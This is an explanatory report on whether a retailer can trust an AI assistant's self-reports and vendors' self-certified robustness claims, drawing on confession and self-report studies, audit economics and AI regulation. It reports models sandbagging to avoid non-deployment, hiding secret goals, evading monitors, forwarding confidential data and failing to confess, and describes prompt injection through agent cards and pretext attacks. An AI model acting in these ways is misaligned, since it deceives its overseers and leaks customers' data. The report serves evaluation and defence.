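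OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Averaged over the tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed is higher. It would be 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, and about 9% if it misbehaved in half of them.

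In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter from a chef, alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the judge missed more of these failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. This supports the argument about incentives. However, the experiment had no comparison run without the reward for confessions, so it can't show how much of the improvement that reward caused.

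Barak and colleagues also used a range of tests to compare the model's confessions before and after training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say outright that it had failed an objective, while the untrained one more often said it was unsure. Training may have improved thoroughness more than honesty, since there may have been little deliberate concealment to remove. In almost all the cases OpenAI examined where the model failed to confess, it was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't noticed its mistake.

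Confessions are therefore least likely to help in the case that most worries the retailer, where a caller deceives the assistant and it doesn't confess because it hasn't detected anything wrong.

Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, which gave the model a reason to fail on purpose, known as sandbagging, by telling it that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, fewer confessions counted as full admissions. Barak and colleagues read through the misses and found that most were borderline. The model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. An assistant could likewise admit to reading out an address without explaining why, and the retailer would need that explanation to prevent another leak.

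### Admitting hidden goals and reporting misbehaviour

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) used a simpler method called self-report fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. The model gave a false answer in half of the exchanges, and in all of them it then answered honestly when asked whether its answer had been true.

Researchers tested the original GPT-4.1 and a fine-tuned version on longer tasks in which the system prompt gave the model a secret goal and told it to keep the goal confidential. In one task, the model acted as a tutor and had to get the user to accept a suspicious link. The researchers then asked the model whether it had hidden goals and scored its answers using F1, which is 1 only if the model admits every hidden goal and never claims one it doesn't have. The original model always denied having a hidden goal and scored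 0, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.98. The fine-tuned model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

The training had no significant effect on how often the model achieved the secret goal or escaped a monitor. What a model says about itself can therefore change a lot without its conduct changing. Here the model became more honest about itself, but its conduct could also have shown no change if it had learned to deny its goals more convincingly.

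Li and colleagues found that the model had to learn to make the mistakes as well as admit them. When they trained it only to admit false answers that they had placed in the conversation, it no longer revealed details of the secret goal on any task. The training also reduced how often the model followed a system instruction over a conflicting user instruction, from 72% to 61%. The retailer could therefore end up with an assistant that is more honest but easier for callers to talk out of its rules.

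The secret goal was in the system prompt, so the model could read it when questioned. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the results might not hold for a goal learned in training. The model also reported what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. Questions about causing harm worked less well than questions about hidden goals, possibly because earlier training had taught the model not to call itself harmful.

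Another approach is to have an agent report misbehaviour as it happens. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, gave agents a tool for reporting their own scheming. They collected about 400 pairs of example runs per model, in which the system prompt told the agent to pursue a hidden side task. They inserted a call to the reporting tool next to each action that served the side task and fine-tuned the models on the edited runs. They aimed to make reporting an automatic part of misbehaving, without changing the agent's goals.

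Their main measure is the chance that an attack succeeds and goes undetected:

$$P(\text{success}) \times P(\text{undetected} \mid \text{success})$$

"Attack" here means the agent's own hidden task, not a trick by an outsider. Across 15 test environments, the rate fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1, from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 33% to 14% for GPT-4.1 mini. These are shares of all runs, as is OpenAI's 4.4%. If GPT-4.1 still succeeded in 56% of runs after the training, about one success in nine went unreported. False reports on innocent tasks were close to zero.

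The habit extended to misbehaviour that nobody had requested. In one scenario, an agent managing a company's inbox forwarded confidential information to a competitor and also called the reporting tool.

But Lee and colleagues made the agent report itself less often by rewriting the system prompt to present the side task as routine compliance work. Callers to the retailer use the same trick when they present an improper request as an ordinary one. Combining self-reports with a separate monitoring model worked best, because prompts that got past one tended not to get past the other.

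### Whether honesty about the past extends to forecasts

All three methods train a model to report something it has done, is doing or has been told to do. The retailer wants to know what its assistant will do when a caller attacks it, and none of the methods directly trains a model to predict that.

Li and colleagues used only 770 examples to train models to admit errors about school-level facts, and the models also became more honest about secret goals. This gives some reason to hope that a model trained to admit errors might also become more willing to say "I could probably be fooled".

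Even a model that is willing to answer honestly needs to know the answer, and before an attack the conversation rarely contains the kind of evidence that a confession can draw on. A perfectly honest assistant could predict that it would never give an address to a stranger, then give one to a stranger it mistook for the account holder.

Developers could train a model to forecast its own behaviour, but Blandfort and Pawar found that this kind of training has limited benefits beyond the tasks used in training. They trained each of four models to predict features of its next response, such as the second word. On new kinds of question, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. But the correlation between how often it said it would behave in certain ways and how often it did so hardly changed, rising from 0.18 to 0.19. Training on rates of behaviour improved forecasts of rates only for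 some kinds of behaviour. An assistant trained to forecast its leaks to people posing as couriers might therefore be no better at forecasting its leaks to people posing as husbands.

The reward for an honest forecast can also be very small. Suppose a developer scores each forecast by its squared error, as in the Brier score. If the true chance of a leak is $p$ and the assistant states $s$, its expected error is

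$$p(1-p) + (p-s)^2$$

The assistant scores best by stating the true chance, $p$, that an attack will work. If it says zero instead, its average error rises by $p^2$. That is about 0.03 for an attack that works 18% of the time. For one that works 2% of the time, it is 0.0004, and even a slight preference for reassuring answers elsewhere in training could outweigh so small a penalty. The developer could use a score that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, or train mostly on attacks that often succeed. Either way, the developer would first have to attack the assistant many times to find the right forecasts.

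## When developers certify their own systems

A self-certification is a developer's or vendor's declaration, without an independent check, that its own system meets a standard. A developer that has attacked its own assistant thousands of times has better grounds than the assistant does for calling it secure, but the developer also earns money if the retailer believes the claim.

### Why a free claim tells a buyer so little

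Suppose two vendors each offer the retailer an assistant. One assistant leaks another customer's details to 1 in 100 callers who attack it, and the other to 20 in 100. Each vendor knows its own figure, but the retailer knows neither. Both vendors claim on their websites, "Our assistant resists manipulation." Publishing the claim costs nothing, the retailer can't check it, and neither vendor loses anything if it is false. The vendor with the weaker assistant therefore has as much reason to make the claim as the other, so it doesn't help the retailer choose.

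Economists call a vendor's unverified claims about its own product "cheap talk". Cheap talk can be informative when both sides want the same thing. A retailer can believe a vendor about which number to call for support, because the vendor gains nothing by lying. The retailer has less reason to believe the vendor's claim that its product doesn't leak, since a vendor with a leaky product would gain by making the same claim.

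Now suppose a vendor offers to pay the retailer $1,000 for every leak in the first year. The contract is worth $10,000 to whichever vendor wins it, and about 100 attackers will call. The robust vendor expects one leak, so it keeps $9,000. The fragile vendor expects 20 leaks and would lose $10,000. Only the robust vendor gains by making the offer, so the offer itself is evidence of robustness. It is a costly signal, an idea that Michael Spence made famous in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). If $V$ is the value of the contract, $n$ the number of attackers, $L$ the payment per leak, and $p$ each product's leak rate, the offer separates the two vendors when

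$$n\,p_{\text{robust}}\,L < V < n\,p_{\text{fragile}}\,L$$

The payment per leak has to be between $500 and $10,000. Below $500, the fragile vendor could afford to make the offer too.

The retailer would learn nothing about leaks from a $5,000 certificate, because either vendor could buy one at the same price. The warranty also works only if someone notices the leaks. If the retailer discovers one in ten, the fragile vendor expects to pay only $2,000 and can profitably make the same offer. And a vendor that has never tested its product may offer the warranty without knowing that the product is fragile.

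Legal liability can work like the warranty if the people harmed can prove what happened. A vendor can also let the retailer check its claim by providing a test copy and permission to attack it. Twenty independent attackers would have about a 99% chance of getting at least one leak from the fragile assistant, compared with 18% for the robust one, so the fragile assistant's vendor would probably find a reason to refuse the test.

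### Whether silence gives a weak product away

Some economists are more optimistic. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that buyers' suspicion can force sellers to reveal what they know. Suppose four vendors have leak rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and can withhold their test results but not falsify them. If all four stay silent, a sensible buyer assumes the average, 9%, so the vendors at 1% and 5% do better by publishing. Once they have, the average among the silent vendors is 15%, so the vendor at 10% publishes too. Only the worst vendor stays silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that it is the worst.

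The argument fails if a vendor has an innocent reason for not publishing a result. A small vendor may never have tested its assistant, and Google's model card for Gemini 3 gave no prompt-injection figure, possibly for reasons other than a bad result. The argument also fails if vendors can choose which tests to report. Suppose a mediocre assistant has a 30% chance of a spotless result on any one test. If its vendor runs eight independent tests, it has a 94% chance of getting at least one spotless result, which it can publish without writing anything false.

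Buyers also have to notice what developers leave out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory experiment in which people were not suspicious enough of senders who withheld information, and senders took advantage of this. The retailer can partly protect itself by naming one test, with a fixed attacker and number of tries, and asking every bidder for its result. A bidder would then find it much harder to justify leaving the result out.

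### Energy Star labels for products that did not exist

The US government's Energy Star label marks products that use less energy than comparable ones. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators tested what a manufacturer had to do to get the label. They invented four companies, with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and submitted 20 fictitious products. Fifteen got the label, including a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and an air cleaner whose picture on the company's website showed a feather duster stuck to a space heater.

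For 16 of the 20 products, the programme relied on the manufacturer's own figures. Officials queried one of these, a dehumidifier, because its efficiency seemed too high, but approved it after the fake company confirmed the number by email. The other four products required independent verification. Officials rejected a fan after finding that the laboratory named on the form had never tested it, and a light bulb because it lacked certification from an approved laboratory. They approved the air cleaner without checking that it met the required safety standard, and had not responded about a string of lights when the investigation ended. Requiring outside testing therefore helped only when someone contacted the tester or asked for proof.

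The investigation shows that a dishonest company could easily get a label, but it did not measure how many labels on real products were false. Officials pointed out that they tested some products already on sale and that competitors tested one another's products. GAO did not assess those later checks, though complaints from competitors had led the government to act over some LG refrigerators. Officials also hoped that a warning about false statements would deter fraud, but it appeared on only some forms and cited the wrong part of the US legal code.

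A form about an AI system's robustness would probably be even easier to abuse, because there are standard procedures for measuring electricity use but not resistance to manipulation. But OpenAI and Anthropic are real companies with reputations to lose, and outsiders start attacking their models as soon as they go on sale. A small vendor of customer-service assistants gets much less of this attention, so its position is closer to that of the companies GAO invented.

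### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

An outside check can also fail because the company under inspection hires the inspector. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Heavily polluting plants there had to submit a yearly audit, and they chose and paid the auditor themselves. The rules looked strict. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. Yet the average audit cost about 24,000 rupees, less than the cost of taking all the readings properly, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

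The experiment covered 473 plants and changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of them. Those plants could no longer choose their auditor; Duflo and colleagues assigned one at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the real cost of the work. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

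Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

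Duflo and colleagues made all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They do have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. A buyer therefore shouldn't conclude that having someone else pay the auditor is enough.

They also warn that the results may not apply in other sectors. Two honest teams measuring the same chimney within a few weeks should get similar readings, but two honest teams attacking the same AI assistant may get different results because one is better at it. A second team's success therefore doesn't prove that the first lied, and an AI version of the repeat visits would have to rerun the same attacks on the same configuration. Random assignment also needs a good supply of auditors. Few organisations can currently test a leading model well, though many more could check whether a shop's assistant gives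 out addresses.

The incentive to please a paying client also applies to AI evaluators. An evaluator that depends on a developer for future contracts or early access to its next model has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

### What AI developers publish and who checks it

Most public evidence on the robustness of leading models comes from the developers' own system cards. After release, outsiders can attack the product, but they usually can't rerun the developer's private tests or examine unreleased versions. They can therefore discover that a product is weaker than its card suggests more easily than they can confirm a particular number in the card.

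Developers also pay outside firms to test their systems. These firms bring other skills, but the client may still decide what they attack and for how long. The coding agent that scored 0.00% in a commissioned test broke as soon as a researcher designed an attack for it. UK AISI is a government body, so it doesn't depend on developers for its income, and it has published unflattering results about Mythos 5. It still needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release. GAO's investigators used ordinary accounts for their covert chatbot tests, so they needed nobody's permission, but they saw only what a customer sees.

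The largest US developers have promised to go further. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. Each company is to set up internal controls, hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and have a committee of its board review the reports. In December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

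President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Each company will hire its own auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment. No equivalent of the repeat visits has been announced either.

Even a rigorous audit of this kind might not answer the retailer's question. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A model could meet that standard and still read out a customer's address to a caller with a convincing pretext.

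The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, lets an agent publish an "agent card", a file listing its name, provider, skills, web address and accepted login methods. Other agents read the card to decide whether to send that agent work. They find out at once if the login details are wrong, because the connection fails, but they get no such signal if a skill is described incorrectly. A digital signature on the card can prove who published it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the contents are true.

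Suppose a delivery company's agent lists "secure handling of customer data" among its skills. If a retailer's assistant sends it addresses on that basis, the assistant is relying on a claim that any agent could make and that no person has read. An attacker could also put a prompt injection in the description, since the assistant has to read it. The retailer should keep its own list of approved partners and treat such descriptions as untrusted text.

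### Where the law accepts a developer's own assessment

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest general requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, the provider may assess for itself whether its system complies, and no outside body has to examine the system first. The provider checks its technical documentation and quality management against the Act, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. A provider of biometric systems can do this only if it has fully applied recognised standards; otherwise it needs an approved outside assessor, known as a notified body. AI in products such as lifts goes through the assessment required by existing product-safety law.

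The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no maximum attack success rate. Most AI researchers count resistance to people who exploit a system's weaknesses as part of robustness, but the Act puts it under cybersecurity and uses "robustness" mainly for errors and faults. A buyer who wants to know about manipulation should therefore read the cybersecurity part of the provider's documents. The instructions for use must state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect.

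A declaration under the Act deserves some weight, because authorities can demand the documents behind it and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But these duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An ordinary customer-service assistant probably isn't high-risk anyway. Its provider must ensure that customers know they are talking to a machine, and data-protection law makes the retailer responsible for keeping customers' details secure, but neither duty requires anyone to certify that the assistant resists manipulation.

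The Act also requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models, including models a retailer might build on. The provider can do this testing itself.

The United States has no comparable federal law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These penalties make some false claims more costly for developers, but they don't apply to claims about a shop's customer records.

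Congress has three main AI proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who would do the testing. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on independent verification organisations, and MONITOR would also require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

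Supporters of private verification think competition will keep it up to date. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argues for a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Gujarat's experience suggests that accountability matters more than competition. Auditors there competed hard for business, and audits ended up priced too low to be real. Licensing isn't a complete answer either. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, since revised, would have had a Commerce official license and oversee the verifiers, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). But Gujarat's regulator already certified its auditors when 29% of audits falsely reported compliance.

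The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading developers. That wouldn't work for the thousands of businesses that build assistants on those developers' models.

### The case for self-assessment

Developers have good arguments for testing their own systems. They can examine a model's internal workings, its training data and the logs of real conversations, which they may not be able to share with outsiders because of privacy or security. They know which parts of the system they changed recently. They can also test every new version as soon as it is ready, while a product may change so often that an outside report describes a version no longer in use. A full external test might also cost a small vendor more than it earns from the contract.

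These are good reasons for the developer to run most of the tests, but not for leaving the results unchecked. The Gujarat experiment divided the work in a similar way, with the auditors still taking every reading and the independent agency repeating one in five. If an outsider repeats a random 20% of a vendor's tests and would recognise any false result, a vendor with five false results has a 67% chance of being caught, and one with ten has an 89% chance. The penalty also has to be large enough. If a vendor gains $10,000 by exaggerating and has a 20% chance of being caught, it still profits on average from lying when the penalty is below $50,000.

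Rerunning the vendor's tests can't reveal an attack the vendor never tried, so the outsider also needs time to invent new ones. The retailer doesn't have to pay for a complete evaluation. It could ask for the full record of the vendor's tests, have a consultant rerun a random sample, and give the same consultant two days to attack the assistant however they choose.

### Questions to ask about a developer's claim

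The retailer should start by asking who chose the tests, and when. A vendor that chose them after seeing the results could have chosen only those it passed. The results are more reassuring if an outsider chose the attacks, or if the vendor wrote down the test and the definition of failure beforehand. The retailer also needs to know whether the testers could adapt their attacks, and whether they attacked the product on sale or only the underlying model.

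The retailer should next ask who paid for the testing. A tester paid by the vendor may still be honest, so it matters more whether the fee or the next contract depended on the result, and whether anyone repeated part of the work. The retailer should also count payment in kind, such as early access to models, which can matter more to a small research group than money.

The retailer should then ask who could veto publication. If the vendor could, it may have commissioned several reports and released only the good one. The retailer can follow up by asking, "How many outside tests have you commissioned in the past year, and may we see all the reports?" A vendor may have a legitimate reason to delay details of an attack until it has fixed the weakness, but it can still disclose that the attack worked. A contract that lets the vendor correct factual errors is much less worrying than one that lets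 it suppress the report.

Finally, the retailer should ask which attacks succeeded. Anthropic's admission that persistent attackers usually beat Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer is more believable than a bare claim of security, because a developer has little to gain from exaggerating its own failures. A vendor could still admit a few harmless failures to seem honest about the rest. The retailer can check for this by asking for the most serious successful attack, the date it was fixed and the result of the same attack after the fix, and then trying that attack itself.

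## Working out how much weight a claim deserves

The retailer may now have the assistant's own answers, the vendor's results and a count of successful attacks. To combine them, it has to decide how far each should change its mind. For a statement such as "nobody can trick me", this depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the statement is if the assistant is robust than if it is not:

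$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{statement}\mid\text{robust})}{P(\text{statement}\mid\text{fragile})}$$

### What assurances and admissions are worth

Suppose the retailer calls an assistant robust if no more than 5% of attackers get another customer's details in ten conversations, and believes that 30% of the assistants on sale meet this standard. The retailer asks one of these assistants whether it is robust. Nobody has measured how often assistants say yes, so these numbers are only illustrative. If 98% of robust assistants and 95% of fragile ones say yes, the likelihood ratio is 1.03. Out of 1,000 assistants, 294 of the 300 robust ones and 665 of the 700 fragile ones would say yes. A yes therefore raises the retailer's estimate that the assistant is robust from 30% to 294 in 959, or about 31%.

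Suppose the retailer asks a more probing question, such as how a caller might get another customer's address, and 40% of fragile assistants but only 2% of robust ones admit a weakness. That makes 280 fragile assistants and 6 robust ones, so an admission lowers the estimated chance that an assistant is robust from 30% to about 2%. If the assistant admits nothing, the chance is 41% (294 in 714). Admitting nothing here is more informative than the answer to the general question, but much less informative than an admission.

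An assistant's admission of a weakness usually deserves more weight than its claim to be robust, because admissions are rarer. A claim that nearly every assistant makes can't help a reader tell robust assistants from fragile ones. Training and commercial pressure both push assistants towards reassurance, while a robust assistant normally has little reason to invent a weakness.

Some models admit to hidden objectives they don't have. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to Llama-3.3-70B and to a version of it trained to pursue a hidden objective. Both said yes when asked whether they had a hidden objective, so that answer did not distinguish them. When asked about a hidden goal related to how they were evaluated, only the ordinary model said yes, although only the trained one had such a goal. These are single answers from two models, but they show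 that the model that admits to a problem can be the one that doesn't have it.

Cooney and colleagues also asked about four habits, such as inventing citations, that nobody had trained the ordinary models to have. Llama admitted to them in 17.5% to 20% of answers, and two Qwen models in at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions may have been true, since ordinary models do invent citations. But if 20% rather than 2% of robust assistants wrongly admitted a weakness, an admission would lower the retailer's estimate only to 18%.

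A leading question can produce the same problem. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as what to name a cat. When the user said they had already decided on an option, the models agreed that it was the better one 24 percentage points more often on average, and agreement rose in 105 of them. Parikh did not ask models about themselves, but if "I've concluded that you leak addresses. Do you?" raised the admission rates of both robust and fragile assistants by 24 points, an admission would leave a 15% chance that the assistant was robust. Adding "right?" to a question had a less predictable effect, and some newer models agreed less often as a result.

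Models also apologise too readily. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) challenged four small open models on multiple-choice questions by saying, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" OLMo-2 7B began 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers and corrected 33.7% of its wrong ones. The apology was therefore almost no evidence of a mistake, and a changed answer was weak evidence. For Qwen3-4B, a changed answer was stronger evidence when the model had room to reason. With up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. With 96 tokens, the figures were 12.3% and 8.4%. A retailer that challenges its assistant should allow a full reply and ignore the apology.

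Finally, a developer may train a model to be modest. If 90% of robust assistants and 95% of fragile ones say "I could probably be manipulated", the statement lowers the estimated chance that an assistant is robust only from 30% to 29%. Rewarding accurate confessions, as OpenAI did, is different because it doesn't encourage a model to admit faults it doesn't have.

An admission that names a particular trick is useful even from a model that apologises for everything, because the retailer can try the trick.

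### Counting a self-report as test trials

When the assistant forecasts a rate, the retailer can ask how many real test trials the forecast is worth. Let $s$ be the attack success rate the assistant states and $w$ the number of trials the retailer counts it as. If testers then make $n$ real attempts and $k$ succeed, the combined estimate is

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{ws+k}{w+n}$$

Suppose the assistant forecasts that 1% of attacks will succeed, and 6 of 100 real attacks do. If the forecast counts as 10 trials, it adds 0.1 successes, and the estimate is 6.1 in 110, or about 5.5%. If it counts as 1,000 trials, it adds 10 successes, and the estimate is 16 in 1,100, or about 1.5%. The two estimates differ only because of the choice of $w$.

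The formula comes from Bayesian statistics, where a Beta distribution often describes what someone believes about an unknown rate before a test. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) explains that a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ counts as $a+b$ observations. If the forecast counts as 10 trials, $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 9.9. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to language models, including in tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

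The formula doesn't show when the forecast and the tests conflict. If the true rate were 1% and the attacks were independent, six or more of 100 attacks would succeed in only about one in 2,000 such tests. A retailer that sees such a result should conclude that the forecast was wrong and not use the forecast to lower the estimate.

### How the past record sets the number

An assistant's account of its robustness deserves more weight if the assistant accurately forecasts the outcomes of attacks whose results the retailer already knows. Risk analysts test human experts in a similar way. In Cooke's Classical Model, described in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), experts first answer "seed" questions whose answers only the analyst knows. Their scores determine how much their other judgements count.

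*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports testing this method on a panel of language models answering exam questions. The panel's accuracy was 85.85% when five seed questions per subject set the weights and 87.42% when fifty did, so even a few seeds were useful. Those questions were about facts, not the models' own behaviour. For the retailer, the seeds would be past attacks whose results the assistant must not have seen.

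The size of the assistant's past errors gives a rough value for $w$. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, a test of $n$ independent trials typically misses the true rate by $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A forecast that typically misses by $e$ is therefore about as informative as

$$w \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

trials. For attacks that succeed about 5% of the time, a typical miss of 7 percentage points makes a forecast worth about 10 trials. To be worth 1,000, its forecasts would have to miss by only about 0.7 points. If they are always too low by a similar amount, the retailer can first add that amount back, then calculate $w$ from the errors that remain.

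The retailer should also compare the assistant with a simple rule, as a skill score does. If always forecasting the average rate of past attacks would also have missed by 7 points, the assistant has added nothing, because the retailer already had those 10 trials' worth of information.

Prediction-powered inference avoids having to choose $w$. As *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, it corrects predictions for many cases using a smaller number of real results. Suppose the retailer writes 1,000 attacks, and the assistant forecasts an average success rate of 1%. Testers run a random 100 of them. The assistant's forecasts for those also average 1%, but 6% succeed. The corrected estimate is $1\% + (6\%-1\%) = 6\%$, so the overoptimistic forecast has no effect.

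Forecasts that correlate with the real results make the corrected estimate more precise. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) finds, in simulations with language models as judges, that a squared correlation of 0.4 makes a sample about as informative as one 1.5 times its size. Blandfort and Pawar found a correlation of 0.24 between models' forecasts and their behaviour. If that correlation held for individual attacks, its square would be about 0.06, and 100 real tests would be at most as informative as about 106 tests without forecasts.

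### Starting again after a change

A record of good forecasts applies only to the version and configuration that produced it. A new model may have different weaknesses and may describe itself differently, so the retailer should set $w$ back to zero until it has checked some new forecasts.

An AI system's weaknesses can change a good deal between versions. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a single persuasive rewording succeeded on 0.42% of harmful requests against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. The attacks on the newer version used a different attacker model, which may explain part of the increase. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose by 22.8 percentage points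 between two Grok models and by 14.9 points between two GPT models.

Real test results can keep some of their value when only the surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how far a self-driving car's safe winter record supports its safety in summer. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under this and the paper's other assumptions, 1,000 winter runs without a failure replace about 120 summer runs. The calculation assumes the car's software stays the same, so it does not cover a model update. But it suggests that the retailer should heavily discount its old tests, but still use them, when it opens its assistant to a new group of customers.

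### When the account and the behaviour fail together

Adding up pieces of evidence works only if they can go wrong separately. With the 98% and 95% from the first example, if the retailer asked the same assistant 100 times and treated every reassuring answer as independent, its estimate would rise from 30% to 91%. But the answers all come from the same training and instructions, so the hundredth adds almost nothing to the first.

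The problem is worse after an attack, because an attacker who controls what the assistant does may also control what it reports. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks cause a leak, and the assistant has reported 90% of its leaks in ordinary tests. If the attacks don't affect its reports, it will fail to report about 5 of the 50 leaks. If the attackers also suppress the report in half of the cases, it will miss those 25 leaks and two or three of the other 25. Assuming it never reports a leak that didn't happen, the chance that there was a leak when it says "I shared nothing" rises from 0.5% to 2.8%.

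Dziemian and colleagues describe a public competition in which most scenarios required the agent's reply to hide the attack. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models. An attacker who finds such a strategy could therefore cause many hidden failures, and the assistant's reports that nothing went wrong would all have the same cause.

A forecast from a separate session does not have this particular weakness, provided the attacker has not reached the assistant's memory or instructions. After a call, the retailer should ignore a denial when deciding whether to check the logs. An admission is still a good reason to investigate, although an attacker could trigger false admissions to waste the staff's time.

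### Uses that need little trust

A self-report can be useful when acting on it does little harm if it is wrong. If the assistant names the attack most likely to fool it, testers can try that attack first and lose only a few minutes if it fails. Zeng and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that self-reports can suggest useful ideas for attacks, though the benefit was small and depended on the setting. They advise checking self-reports against behaviour before acting on them.

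As results come in, the retailer can shift its testing to the attacks it is least sure about. Kher and colleagues did this by repeatedly choosing the test they expected to reduce uncertainty most. Their method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs on two sets of agent tasks, but it gave little advantage on a set of harmful prompts where the model nearly always behaved the same way. They did not use self-reports, but the retailer could base its initial estimate for each attack on the assistant's forecast, counted as a few trials, so that the forecast matters less as real results accumulate.

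The assistant can also pass a call to staff when it is unsure who is calling. Gondil found that confidence ratings help with this only when a model is well calibrated, so the retailer should still check calls the assistant handles confidently.

Another use is finding conflicting rules. Mittal found that four models stated the same type of rule in only 5 of 45 categories of harm, so a retailer that changes models can't assume the new one interprets its policy the same way. Asking about the policy in several ways may reveal an unintended exception, whether or not the assistant would act on it.

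| Kind of claim | Example | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| General assurance | "Nobody can trick me." | None; ask for a forecast |
| Forecast of a rate | "One caller in 100 would succeed." | Count as a few trials if past forecasts justify it |
| Comparison | "A courier would fool me more easily than a husband." | Choose which attack to try first |
| Stated rule | "I share addresses only with the account holder." | Compare with the written policy |
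| Specific admission | "Someone with an order number could get an address." | Try it immediately |
| Doubt about a current call | "I'm not sure who this is." | Pass the call to staff |
| Denial after a call | "I shared no address." | Check the logs as usual |
| Vendor's test result | "No leaks in 500 attacks." | Rerun a random sample on the same version |

### From the claim to a decision

Suppose the retailer decides before testing to launch the assistant only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of callers who succeed is below 5%.

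The assistant first says that no caller can trick it. This moves the retailer's estimate from 30% to 31%, and the retailer continues testing. In a fresh session, the assistant predicts that 1% of callers would succeed. Asked for its rule, it says it gives an address to the account holder or to anyone who can quote the order number. The retailer never intended the order-number exception, so its testers put that trick at the top of their list.

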